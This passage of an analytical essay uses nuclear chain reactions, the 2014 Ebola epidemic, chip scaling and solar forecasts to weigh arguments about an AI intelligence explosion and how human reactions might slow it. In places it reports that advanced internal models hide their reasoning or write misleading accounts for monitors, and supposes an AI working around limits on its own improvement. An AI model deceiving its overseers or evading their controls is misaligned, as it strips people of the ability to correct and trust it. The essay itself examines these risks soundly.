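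The physicists who designed the bomb at Los Alamos knew that expansion would stop its chain reaction. The energy released heats the core, the core expands, more neutrons escape through the widening gaps between nuclei, and k drops below 1. Robert Serber covered this in his introductory lectures there in April 1943, because the expansion determines how much of the fuel reacts. In the Hiroshima bomb, a little over 1 percent of the roughly 64 kilograms of uranium split before the core blew apart.

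The chain reaction in the Hiroshima bomb stopped after using about 1 percent of its fuel, but the fission of less than a kilogram of uranium was enough to destroy the city. Such growth leaves little time to notice the danger, because at k = 2.3 the last four generations release about 96 percent of the energy. The limit was predictable, but it took effect too late to protect anyone.

### Why the atmosphere could not burn

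During the war, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility of a much larger runaway reaction. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, his calculations suggested that a fission bomb might become hot enough to fuse nuclei in the air. If fusing nitrogen released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and colleagues concluded that this would not happen.

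Three Manhattan Project scientists set out the reasoning in a 1946 report, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. At each temperature, they compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen would produce energy with the rate at which hot electrons would lose energy by emitting radiation, which escapes because air is so transparent to it. Where they did not know a quantity, they chose the most dangerous plausible value, assuming, for instance, that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided with enough energy.

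Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. They came closest at more than 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. Only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. According to the report, such bombs would also increase the losses, because electrons would pass even more energy to the light around them. The three scientists still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and few experiments supported it.

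This case differs from Hanford and the bomb because the growth could not start. Physicists calculated a specific loss of energy and compared it with the gain, so nobody had to rely on the fact that no earlier fire had consumed the atmosphere. To dismiss an intelligence explosion on equally strong grounds, a critic would have to identify what weakens the feedback between AI and AI research, and show that this effect is strong enough to prevent an explosion even under pessimistic assumptions.

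The unforeseen effect at Hanford slowed the reaction, but calculations can also miss effects that strengthen one. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons, two and a half times the predicted amount. Its designers had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. An argument that counts history's unforeseen limits but not its unforeseen accelerators is one-sided.

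### The Chicago pile and self-improving AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, uses an earlier reactor to explain the disagreement. On 2 December 1942, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, Fermi's team started the first human-made self-sustaining chain reaction. They had stacked uranium and graphite bricks in a pile, which Fermi had calculated would reach k = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held the finished pile below that point.

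The team pulled out one rod six inches at a time. At each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, after about 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase. The pile had a k of 1.0006, which would have been only 0.9946 without the delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky calculates that if prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same growth would have taken less than two seconds.

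Yudkowsky then sorts views about AI by their equivalent of k. In an "intelligence fizzle", each improvement leads to too little further improvement, and progress dies down. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1 and growth speeds up gradually across the economy. In an "intelligence explosion", prompt k is far above 1, and an AI system can reinvest its gains quickly, for example by rewriting its own software, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent, but using the pile as a simple case before moving to a harder one.

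The threshold is the part of the comparison that best applies to an intelligence explosion. Below k = 1, the neutron level in a pile with a steady outside source settles at 1/(1 − k) times what the source alone would give. That is 10 times at k = 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. The same sum appears in Walsh's argument about diminishing returns. Someone watching only the neutron count that afternoon would have seen it level off every time before 3:25, and so would have had good reason to expect it to level off again then.

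Generation time also matters for AI, since each system takes time to build and test before it can help with the next one. In a reactor, delayed neutrons make up less than 1 percent of the total, yet they set the pace of the reaction as long as the faster neutrons cannot sustain it alone. New chips or human work could likewise set the pace of AI progress if every round of research needs them, but not if software improvements alone could keep the loop going.

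The reactor's growth figures cannot be applied to an intelligence explosion. Fermi knew what k meant, could predict almost to the layer when the pile would become critical, and could check his calculation by moving a control rod. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so even the ratio between one generation and the next is hard to define, and Yudkowsky does not expect forecasts as exact as Fermi's. Neutrons also do not get better at splitting uranium from one generation to the next. With k fixed, a chain reaction grows exponentially, whereas the more extreme forecasts for AI require each generation to improve faster than the last. Even with his understanding of chain reactions, Fermi was surprised by the xenon at Hanford less than two years after the Chicago experiment.

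Yudkowsky points out another difference, that a heap of uranium bricks does not try to push a cadmium rod back out. The uranium at Hanford was just as passive, so Wheeler, Fermi and DuPont's engineers had to find the xenon and work around it. An AI system that does research could do part of that work itself, by looking for ways around whatever is slowing its own improvement.

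## The 2014 Ebola epidemic: growth slowed by people's reactions

In epidemiology, the reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one patient infects. (It is different from the exponent r in the general growth equation.) Like a reactor's multiplication factor, R has a threshold of 1, above which an epidemic grows and below which it shrinks. Unlike uranium, people can notice that an epidemic is growing and change what they do, which changes R.

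Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of the sick and the dead. The West African epidemic came to light in Guinea in March 2014 and reached Liberia the same month. By the end of August the World Health Organization had counted 3,685 cases, and cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days.

### A forecast of 1.4 million cases

On 26 September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, a projection for Liberia and Sierra Leone by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. Their spreadsheet model follows people from infection through about six days of incubation and six infectious days, which include the time before burial. It sorts patients into three groups: those in a treatment unit, who infect 0.02 people a day; those in the community with precautions and a safe burial, who infect 0.03; and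 those at home without effective isolation, who infect 0.3. Over six days, a patient without isolation therefore infects about 1.8 people, and a patient in either of the other groups infects fewer than 0.2.

The CDC team extended the August trend to 20 January 2015, assuming that nobody would provide more help or change their behaviour, and projected about 550,000 reported cases. To allow for unreported cases, the team compared the number of hospital beds the model predicted with the number that experts thought were in use. Based on this comparison, it multiplied the projection by 2.5, which produced the figure of 1.4 million.

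The model did have a ceiling, because it multiplied each day's new infections by the share of the population not yet infected. That share is the bracket in the logistic equation with C set to the whole population. It slows growth noticeably only when 40 to 50 percent of people have caught the disease, which would have been far too late for Liberia.

The same paper described how people could stop the epidemic much earlier. If about 70 percent of patients were in the two safer groups by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. In a version that relied on treatment units, starting in late September led to a peak of 1,335 new cases a day. Starting a month later raised the peak to 4,178, and a second month's delay raised it to 10,184.

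Meltzer and his colleagues did not expect 1.4 million cases. The United States and international organisations had just promised more help, and the researchers called their higher projections very unlikely if that help arrived quickly. They also suggested that such a model should perhaps be used to project no more than three months ahead. Over its first two weeks or so, the model's estimate for each country had been within 9 percent of the reported total.

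### What happened instead

The no-reaction forecast for Liberia was about 226,000 cases by 27 December. The country had reported 8,012 by then, according to CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015). Sierra Leone had reported 9,409 cases, more than the 7,600 forecast. Weekly cases peaked in mid-September in Liberia but not until mid-November in Sierra Leone, which eventually had more than 14,000 cases in total.

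*Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reports more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Writers who compare this case count with the forecast of 1.4 million exaggerate the error, because the forecast includes an estimate of unreported cases and the count does not. The forecast for reported cases was 550,000, about twenty times the final count.

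The decline started before CDC published its forecast, so the forecast could not have caused it. *Evidence for a Decrease in Transmission of Ebola Virus* found that transmission was falling as early as 17 August in Lofa County, where Liberia's outbreak began. People there were responding to the deaths around them and to health workers.

### Dividing the credit

Foreign organisations and the Liberian government opened treatment units, which isolated patients. At the same time, burial teams took over from relatives who would have washed and touched the body, and people kept away from the sick. *Evidence of behaviour change during an Ebola virus disease outbreak, Sierra Leone* reports that the country's campaign for safe burials enlisted more than 6,000 religious leaders. Among patients exposed at funerals who said whether they had touched the corpse, 65 percent had. *Spatial model of Ebola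 outbreaks contained by behavior change* reports that this share fell significantly after October 2014.

*Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* used CDC's model to separate the effects in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October. It estimated that 20 percent of patients were in treatment units and 35 percent were in community care or had similar protection, including safe burial. The table shows how such shares affect R, calculated by multiplying the model's daily infection rates by six infectious days.

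| Situation in Liberia | Treatment unit | Community precautions | No isolation | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | 10% | 8% | 82% | 1.50 |
| CDC's scenario for ending the epidemic | 25% | 45% | 30% | 0.65 |
| Estimate for late September and October | 20% | 35% | 45% | 0.90 |
| The same without treatment units | 0% | 35% | 65% | 1.23 |
| The same without community precautions | 20% | 0% | 80% | 1.46 |

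On these figures, neither measure would have stopped the growth by itself, and the community precautions did more to slow it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study inferred the shares by fitting the model to the case counts, and in this model growth slows mainly when patients move into safer groups. If people had simply avoided one another, that would have appeared in the model as better isolation.

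In *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes*, Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues (2017) modelled Lofa County more flexibly, letting transmission vary from week to week. The treatment centre there grew from 10 beds in June to about 100 by mid-August. The share of patients who sought care roughly doubled, and isolation cut onward infection from those patients by 62 percent. Trust probably helped, since the centre lacked the usual high, opaque walls and relatives could visit. Funk and his colleagues concluded that both the beds and the greater willingness to use them helped end the outbreak, but the county had only 466 cases.

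Other studies weigh the causes of the slowdown differently. Funk and colleagues cite one that credits hospital beds with preventing more than 50,000 cases in Sierra Leone, and another that attributes Liberia's success to less transmission in the community. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* estimated that contact networks had thinned by about 19 percent by the end of 2014. It also estimated that Liberia's R stayed above 2.3 until mid-October, which is hard to reconcile with weekly cases having peaked a month earlier. The review *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* concludes that the measures overlapped too much to separate their effects with the available evidence.

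The uncertainty about what slowed the epidemic matters less because Ebola's R was initially close to 1, the threshold for growth. Estimates of R at the start range from 1.2 to 2.2. At 1.2, people had to prevent only a sixth of infections to stop the growth, and at 2.2 a little more than half.

### When the growth itself provokes a response

Some of the damping needed no plan. A family that stopped washing its dead lowered R whether or not anyone was counting cases. The organised response went further: health workers counted cases, aimed for zero and added beds and burial teams until the numbers fell. The growth was then no longer open-loop. A forecast that leaves out such reactions can describe the danger correctly and still fail, because the danger makes people act. (Falling fertility was also a human choice, but most couples were not trying to restrain world population.)

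Ebola is a better example for critics of an intelligence explosion than the bomb is. The epidemic killed 11,000 people, but it ended after infecting well under 1 percent of the population, long before the virus ran out of people to infect. The CDC had said in advance that people's reactions could limit its spread.

A slowdown that comes from people's reactions also lasts only as long as people keep reacting. In January 2015, CDC projected about 470 new cases a week in Sierra Leone by mid-March. The projection fell to 140 if 10 percent of unisolated cases moved into safer care each month, and rose to 1,600 if the same share of isolated cases moved out of it. This is a problem for critics of the intelligence explosion idea who rely on this kind of check, because people who believe that something always stops runaway growth have less reason to stop it themselves.

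### Reactions to AI in late 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

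On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He was concerned about recursive self-improvement and warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

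In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a law early in 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, though President Trump could veto it. It is less clear that the election was a reaction to AI. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests, whereas The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the result partly to voters' anxiety about technology. The local results are easier to interpret, because 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, went against the industry (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*).

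Investors reacted too, and AI share prices fell sharply that autumn. Lower share prices make it harder for companies to raise money for chips and data centres, so a long slump would damp growth. But prices can fall because investors doubt the profits, even if nobody is worried about safety, and they can recover just as quickly. Revell (2026) reported in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that, the day after the election, analysts still expected AI investment to remain strong in 2027.

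### A cap that growth outran

A much smaller institution has already tried to restrain growth driven by AI. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals review them, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that the time needed to produce a paper used to limit submissions, and volunteer moderators had to restrain only a few unusually prolific people, but AI weakened that limit. From 1 October, arXiv allowed each submitter only two papers a month while it worked out better rules.

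Submissions in October rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4 percent more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3 percent a month over the previous two years. One month is a short test, and the total might have been higher without the cap. But the day after the cap took effect, the science blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it applies to the person who submits a paper, so large groups can take turns. The cap also doesn't limit the number of submitters. A restriction on one AI company or one state's data centres could fail in the same way if the work moved elsewhere.

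### Why people may not stop AI as they stopped Ebola

A family that avoided an unsafe funeral protected itself, even if its neighbours carried on as before. But an AI company that slows down on its own may lose customers and investors to a rival while the danger remains. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Governments may likewise fear that a rival state will pull ahead, and some American opponents of AI regulation already argue that regulation helps China.

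Ebola was also hard to miss. In Lofa County it killed about two-thirds of the people known to have caught it, usually within days. AI companies, by contrast, have models far stronger than those the public can use, and some of their staff want to keep future ones internal. Keeping them internal could protect the public from misuse without slowing recursive self-improvement, since a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. It would also hide more of the growth from the outsiders who were supposed to restrain it.

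Even the companies may misread what they see. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. There have been warnings, including a November cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled. But if a system became able to deceive its overseers, they might not notice any failure before the most serious one.

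A response can also come too late. Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone together were doubling about every 20 days, and in CDC's model a month's delay roughly tripled the peak. Burnham's agreement will take until at least 2027, and the new Congress has yet to meet. If AI capability on some scale doubled once a year, it would double during a year of negotiation. If it doubled every month, it would grow 4,096-fold in the same year. Under hyperbolic growth, a delay of fixed length allows a larger and larger increase, so a political process that was fast enough at first could become too slow without changing.

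In one respect AI should be much easier to slow than a virus. Ebola responders had to reach people across countries with more than 10 million inhabitants, whereas Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a single Saturday and planned to call OpenAI's within days. A virus copies itself inside its victims, but advanced AI needs scarce chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Governments can find those buildings and refuse permission for new ones. Hashim reports that the bank Goldman Sachs warned after the election that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion of American data-centre capacity.

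Such bans would leave existing chips running, and companies could keep using them to improve their software. How much the bans would slow AI depends on how much more hardware is needed for further progress. The CDC could tell governments that isolating about 70 percent of patients would end the epidemic, but nobody has worked out a comparable target for chips.

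## Computer chips: the end of rising clock speeds and the growing cost of Moore's law

Chipmakers have already run into limits that no government imposed. Progress in chips fed on itself, because engineers designed new chips on computers built with older ones, and sales of each generation paid for research on the next. For decades this loop drove two trends that people often lump together as "Moore's law".

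Moore's law in the strict sense describes the number of components on a chip. Most of these are transistors, the tiny electrical switches that do the computing. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years. A second trend, Dennard scaling, is named after Robert Dennard of IBM, who with his colleagues published a rule in 1974 for making transistors smaller. Under this rule, smaller transistors would also be faster and use proportionally less power. Dennard scaling failed around 2005, but transistor counts kept rising.

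### Why shrinking kept chips cool

The power a chip uses for switching is roughly

P = NCV²f

where N is the number of transistors, C is the capacitance of each one (how much charge it takes to switch it, per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles the chip runs through each second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 70 percent of its old size. What happens to the heat depends on whether they can lower the voltage as well.

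| Change in one generation | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 |

Each generation, a chip of the same size does 2.8 times as much switching. It produces the same heat as before if the voltage falls, but twice as much if the voltage stays fixed.

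Real chips never followed the rule exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, describes an earlier power crisis in the 1980s, when processor power rose from about 1 watt to more than 10. Manufacturers solved this by switching from nMOS circuits to CMOS circuits, which draw much less current between switches and used roughly a tenth of the power. That saving let them keep the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s. They then lowered the voltage in step with transistor size, but power per area still rose, by a factor of 30 over the whole period. This was mainly because designers doubled the clock frequency each generation instead of raising it by 40 percent, largely by having the chip do less work in each cycle.

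The supply voltage stopped falling at about 1 volt. A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, and it switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that. Lowering the supply voltage without losing speed therefore means lowering the threshold. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. Based on the figures in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006), lowering the threshold by 0.1 volts increases leakage about tenfold, so lowering it by 0.3 volts would increase leakage about a thousandfold. The leakage comes from electrons with enough heat energy to cross the barrier, and shrinking the transistor does not reduce that energy. By the mid-2000s, leakage was so large that lowering both voltages further would have increased a fast chip's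 total power.

Current also began to leak through the insulating layer between a transistor's control electrode and the channel beneath it. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the layer's minimum thickness at about seven atoms, below which too much current gets through. Engineers solved this leak in 2007 with a hafnium-based insulator, which could be physically thicker and work just as well. They have found no comparable fix for the threshold voltage.

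### Forecasts of 20 gigahertz

In February 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, predicted that a processor in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 gigahertz (GHz), or billions of cycles per second. Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* reports a slightly more modest plan, for 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade. The industry's shared roadmap of 2001, summarised in Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), projected 5.2 GHz for 2005, 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. Gelsinger was about right on the number of transistors, but Intel's fastest processors in 2010 ran at less than 4 GHz, and clock frequencies have stayed at around 4 to 6 GHz since.

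These forecasts failed even though the limit was known. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Dennard pointed out the threshold-voltage problem in the 1974 paper itself. In 1995 he and two co-authors expected leakage to remain manageable until about 2004, which was very nearly right. Gelsinger warned of excessive power in the same talk in which he predicted 20 to 30 GHz. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reports his warning that, unless designs changed, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface five years later.

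The roadmap contained the same contradiction. It described leakage as a serious problem, especially from 2007, yet its figures lowered the supply voltage to 0.4 volts by 2016 and allowed the leakage current to rise a thousandfold. This was partly because the roadmap listed requirements for suppliers as well as predictions. A requirement that nobody knew how to meet was called a "red brick". Habit probably also played a part. In 1989 Gelsinger and his colleagues at Intel forecast a clock speed of just over 250 megahertz for 2000, but by then Intel was selling chips six times as fast. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, recalls that forecast as an underestimate, but his 2001 forecast was too high by at least as much.

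This case does not fit the second step of the historical argument, that nobody foresees the limit. Specialists knew the mechanism thirty years in advance and the date about ten years in advance. By the time the limit took effect, clock frequencies had risen about 5,000-fold since Intel's first microprocessor in 1971.

### Many processors instead of a faster one

Intel cancelled two fast, hot designs in 2004, and the industry began to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Gelsinger had recommended this in 2001, using his colleague Fred Pollack's rule of thumb that doubling a processor's size multiplies its performance by only about 1.4. Two processors of the original size can do nearly twice the work of one, if the work can be divided between them. Two slower cores can also run at a lower voltage than a single fast one, which saves power.

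Dennard and his co-authors estimated in 2006 that, over two further generations, a manufacturer could fit four times as many processors on a chip without raising its total power, and that each processor would be about a third faster. The chip could then do a bit more than five times the computation, compared with about eight times under ideal Dennard scaling. If engineers could solve several other problems, as the estimate assumed, much of the old growth could continue without the old rise in clock speeds.

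But not all work can be divided among processors. If a tenth of a program has to run one step after another, even an unlimited number of processors cannot make it more than ten times faster. Graphics suits parallel computing because the colour of each pixel can be worked out separately. Graphics processors (GPUs) with hundreds of simple cores were already on sale for video games, and by 2010 some could do more than a trillion operations a second, the figure Gelsinger had predicted for a processor at 20 to 30 GHz.

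Neural networks also suit GPUs, since their calculations are mostly multiplications and additions that can run in parallel. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a large network on two gaming cards in less than a week, and it won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Developers have since trained large language models on thousands of GPUs or similar chips at once.

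The end of Dennard scaling has been a ceiling on the clock speed of a single processor for twenty years, but it barely delayed growth in the total amount of computation. Total computation turned out to matter more for AI, so someone who correctly saw in 2005 that clock speeds had stalled would have been wrong to conclude that this would hold AI back.

Heat is still a problem, however. A typical desktop processor of 2005 used about 100 watts, while the leading AI chips now use more than 1,000 and need elaborate cooling. Like the engineers at Hanford, chipmakers have partly offset the damping with greater inputs, in this case more power and cooling.

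### Eighteen times as many researchers

Moore's law met a slower kind of damping. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by adding up research spending at Intel and several dozen other chipmakers and equipment suppliers, then dividing the total by the wage of a highly skilled worker. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, which rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip density was still doubling every two years, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate must have fallen to an eighteenth of what it had been. The team found similar declines in almost every case they examined.

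The number depends on which companies are included. Counting Intel alone makes the decline much steeper, which could mean that Intel became worse at research, rather than that ideas became harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a more basic objection. It argues that after 25 doublings had made chips about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, no one should be surprised that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers (slightly more than the published figure). In absolute terms, a researcher in 2014 added vastly more transistors to a chip than one in 1971. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but exponential and hyperbolic growth are defined by percentage rates, so the research effort needed for each doubling is the right measure for an intelligence explosion.

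Measured that way, the damping was quite mild. The 43 years contain between 21 and 22 doublings, so each doubling took, on average, only about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. Companies could afford the larger research teams because better chips opened new markets, from personal computers to phones.

If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, the industry would have needed about 250 years to make the progress it made in 43, and the last doubling alone would have taken 34 years. This rough calculation assumes that the difficulty depends only on the density already reached, and that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The result corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the general growth equation, which means that growth slows a great deal but never reaches a ceiling.

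The real industry is somewhere between these cases. Research effort rose 18-fold in 43 years, or 7 percent a year, while the world economy grows at about 3 percent. Chip research can therefore keep growing that fast only by taking an ever larger share of the economy. If research effort grew by only 3 percent a year, density would double about every four and a half years under the same assumptions.

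Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses the study by Bloom and colleagues as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first, and he argues that replacing people with AI systems does not help because the remaining fish are still harder to catch. But Moore's law lasted for decades under these conditions because the number of researchers kept rising. If AI systems did the research, and more computing power meant more of them, research effort could rise by far more than 14 percent with each doubling. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, modelled an effect of this kind in 1985. Research productivity may also fall at a different rate in AI software than in chips.

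Thorstad also doubts that more transistors bring a proportionate gain in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. His general point is serious, but the board games are weak evidence for it, because chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale. Every extra 400 points on that scale multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning.

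### Chip scaling in 2026

When Thorstad wrote, many forecasters expected Moore's law to end this decade, and most of the others thought it had already ended. Transistors are still shrinking. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, plans to start volume production of its next major generation, A14, in 2028, after a trial phase in 2027. *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026) reports that A14 is on schedule, and *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) reports that it is progressing faster than the previous generation, N2, did at the same stage. Two variants, A13 and A12, are due in 2029. But TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said in July that it now takes five to seven years to develop a generation like A14, build the factories and reach mass production (*魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028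 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場*, TechNews, 2026).

The gains are also much smaller than they used to be. In November TSMC declared its A14 process ready for chip designers. With special "Boost Cells", TSMC promises 14 percent more performance or 23 percent less power than N2P, an improved version of N2 (Shilov 2026, *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*). Under Dennard scaling, one generation made transistors 40 percent faster and at the same time halved the power each one used.

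Memory has improved more slowly. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) reports that the cells TSMC uses for fast on-chip memory have barely shrunk since 2020, and that the A14 process would make them nearly 20 percent smaller. If their density had doubled every two years, a cell in 2028 would take up a sixteenth of its 2020 area, instead of about four-fifths. This matters for AI because processors spend much of their time and energy fetching data, and fast memory close to the cores reduces both.

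TSMC is making up for part of this by expanding capacity. Shilov (2026), in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, calls the current expansion unprecedented. It includes more factories for N2 and more capacity for joining several chips side by side or stacking them, so that a product can contain more transistors even if each one is hardly smaller. Total computing power can grow quickly this way, but more of the growth now has to come from spending. A new factory already cost well over $2 billion in 2001, and a leading one now costs around ten times as much. A slump in investment can more easily interrupt growth that depends on buying more hardware than growth that comes from making each chip better.

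### Does a successor always arrive?

Ray Kurzweil's answer to limits like these is his "law of accelerating returns". Whenever a technology nears a barrier, he argues, people invent another one that takes over. In computing, he traces this succession from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. He plots the calculations per second that a dollar buys, a measure that has grown roughly exponentially, or faster, for more than a century. On an updated version of his chart, the seven most recent points are all Nvidia GPUs, so the end of rising clock speeds hardly shows.

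The history of chips supports Kurzweil in several places, including the change to CMOS in the 1980s and the new insulator of 2007. In both cases, however, the successor existed before the crisis. Engineers invented CMOS in 1963, two decades before they needed it to save power, and the 2001 roadmap already listed new insulating materials as a likely solution for about 2007. This suggests that anyone who relies on Kurzweil's law should check whether a working candidate for the next step already exists. There was none for the threshold voltage, and no replacement for the silicon transistor has brought 20 GHz processors to market.

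Kurzweil also chose a field in which new technologies had kept replacing old ones. Aircraft fit his argument less well. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander attributes the rise in the air speed record to three or four generations of engine technology, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. That succession stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, a record that the American spy plane SR-71 set in July 1976 and still holds.

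This limit was economic rather than physical. In 1967 the X-15, an experimental rocket plane, flew at more than 7,200 kilometres an hour, although it did not qualify for the same record because a bomber carried it into the air. Nobody wanted to pay to turn this faster technology into an ordinary aircraft. Alexander suggests that a good economist could have predicted this. Top passenger speeds have even fallen, because Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, retired in 2003 without a successor.

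New technology can also fail to restore the old pace. Thorstad cites drug research, where American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s, even though genetic engineering and automated screening of chemicals came into use during that time. The decline was milder in farm research. Between 1971 and 1991 rich countries raised their spending on it by more than 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15 percent.

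Kurzweil's succession is thus a common pattern rather than a law. It requires a candidate technology and buyers willing to pay for it. Computing had both for most of its history, while supersonic flight lost its customers when there were still candidate technologies. AI companies are spending far more on chips than any buyer ever spent on fast aircraft, so a lack of demand is unlikely to stop chip progress as long as they expect the spending to pay off.

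## Slowdowns predicted too early: solar power and AI task length

Gelsinger expected clock speeds to keep rising, but they stopped rising. Energy forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power. Year after year, they expected its growth to level off, but it continued.

The best-known forecasts appear in the *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra regularly updates a chart that compares actual yearly solar installations with those in each edition's main scenario. The actual line climbs steeply, and the IEA's lines branch off from it almost horizontally. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the IEA raised its starting point every year to match the latest data, but assumed installations would then stay at about that level.

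In 2018 the IEA's main scenario showed annual solar installations falling to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). (In full sun, a gigawatt of panels produces about as much power as a large nuclear reactor.) The world installed about 100 GW in 2018 and around 600 GW in 2024.

Commercial forecasts were also too low. The forecasts in the table come from pv magazine, Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed?* and PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The actual figures are approximate.

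| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2016 | 131 GW of all renewables in 2018 | 180 GW |
| IEA, 2018 | 90 GW of solar a year by 2035 | 600 GW in 2024 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019 | 124 to 157 GW of solar in 2021 | 180 GW |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | at most 125 GW of solar a year through 2024 | 600 GW in 2024 |

### Why the forecasts flattened and solar did not

The IEA did not present its main scenario as a prediction. The scenario assumed that governments would carry out the policies they had announced and add no new ones, but governments did add new ones. The CDC's Ebola projection similarly assumed that nobody would react.

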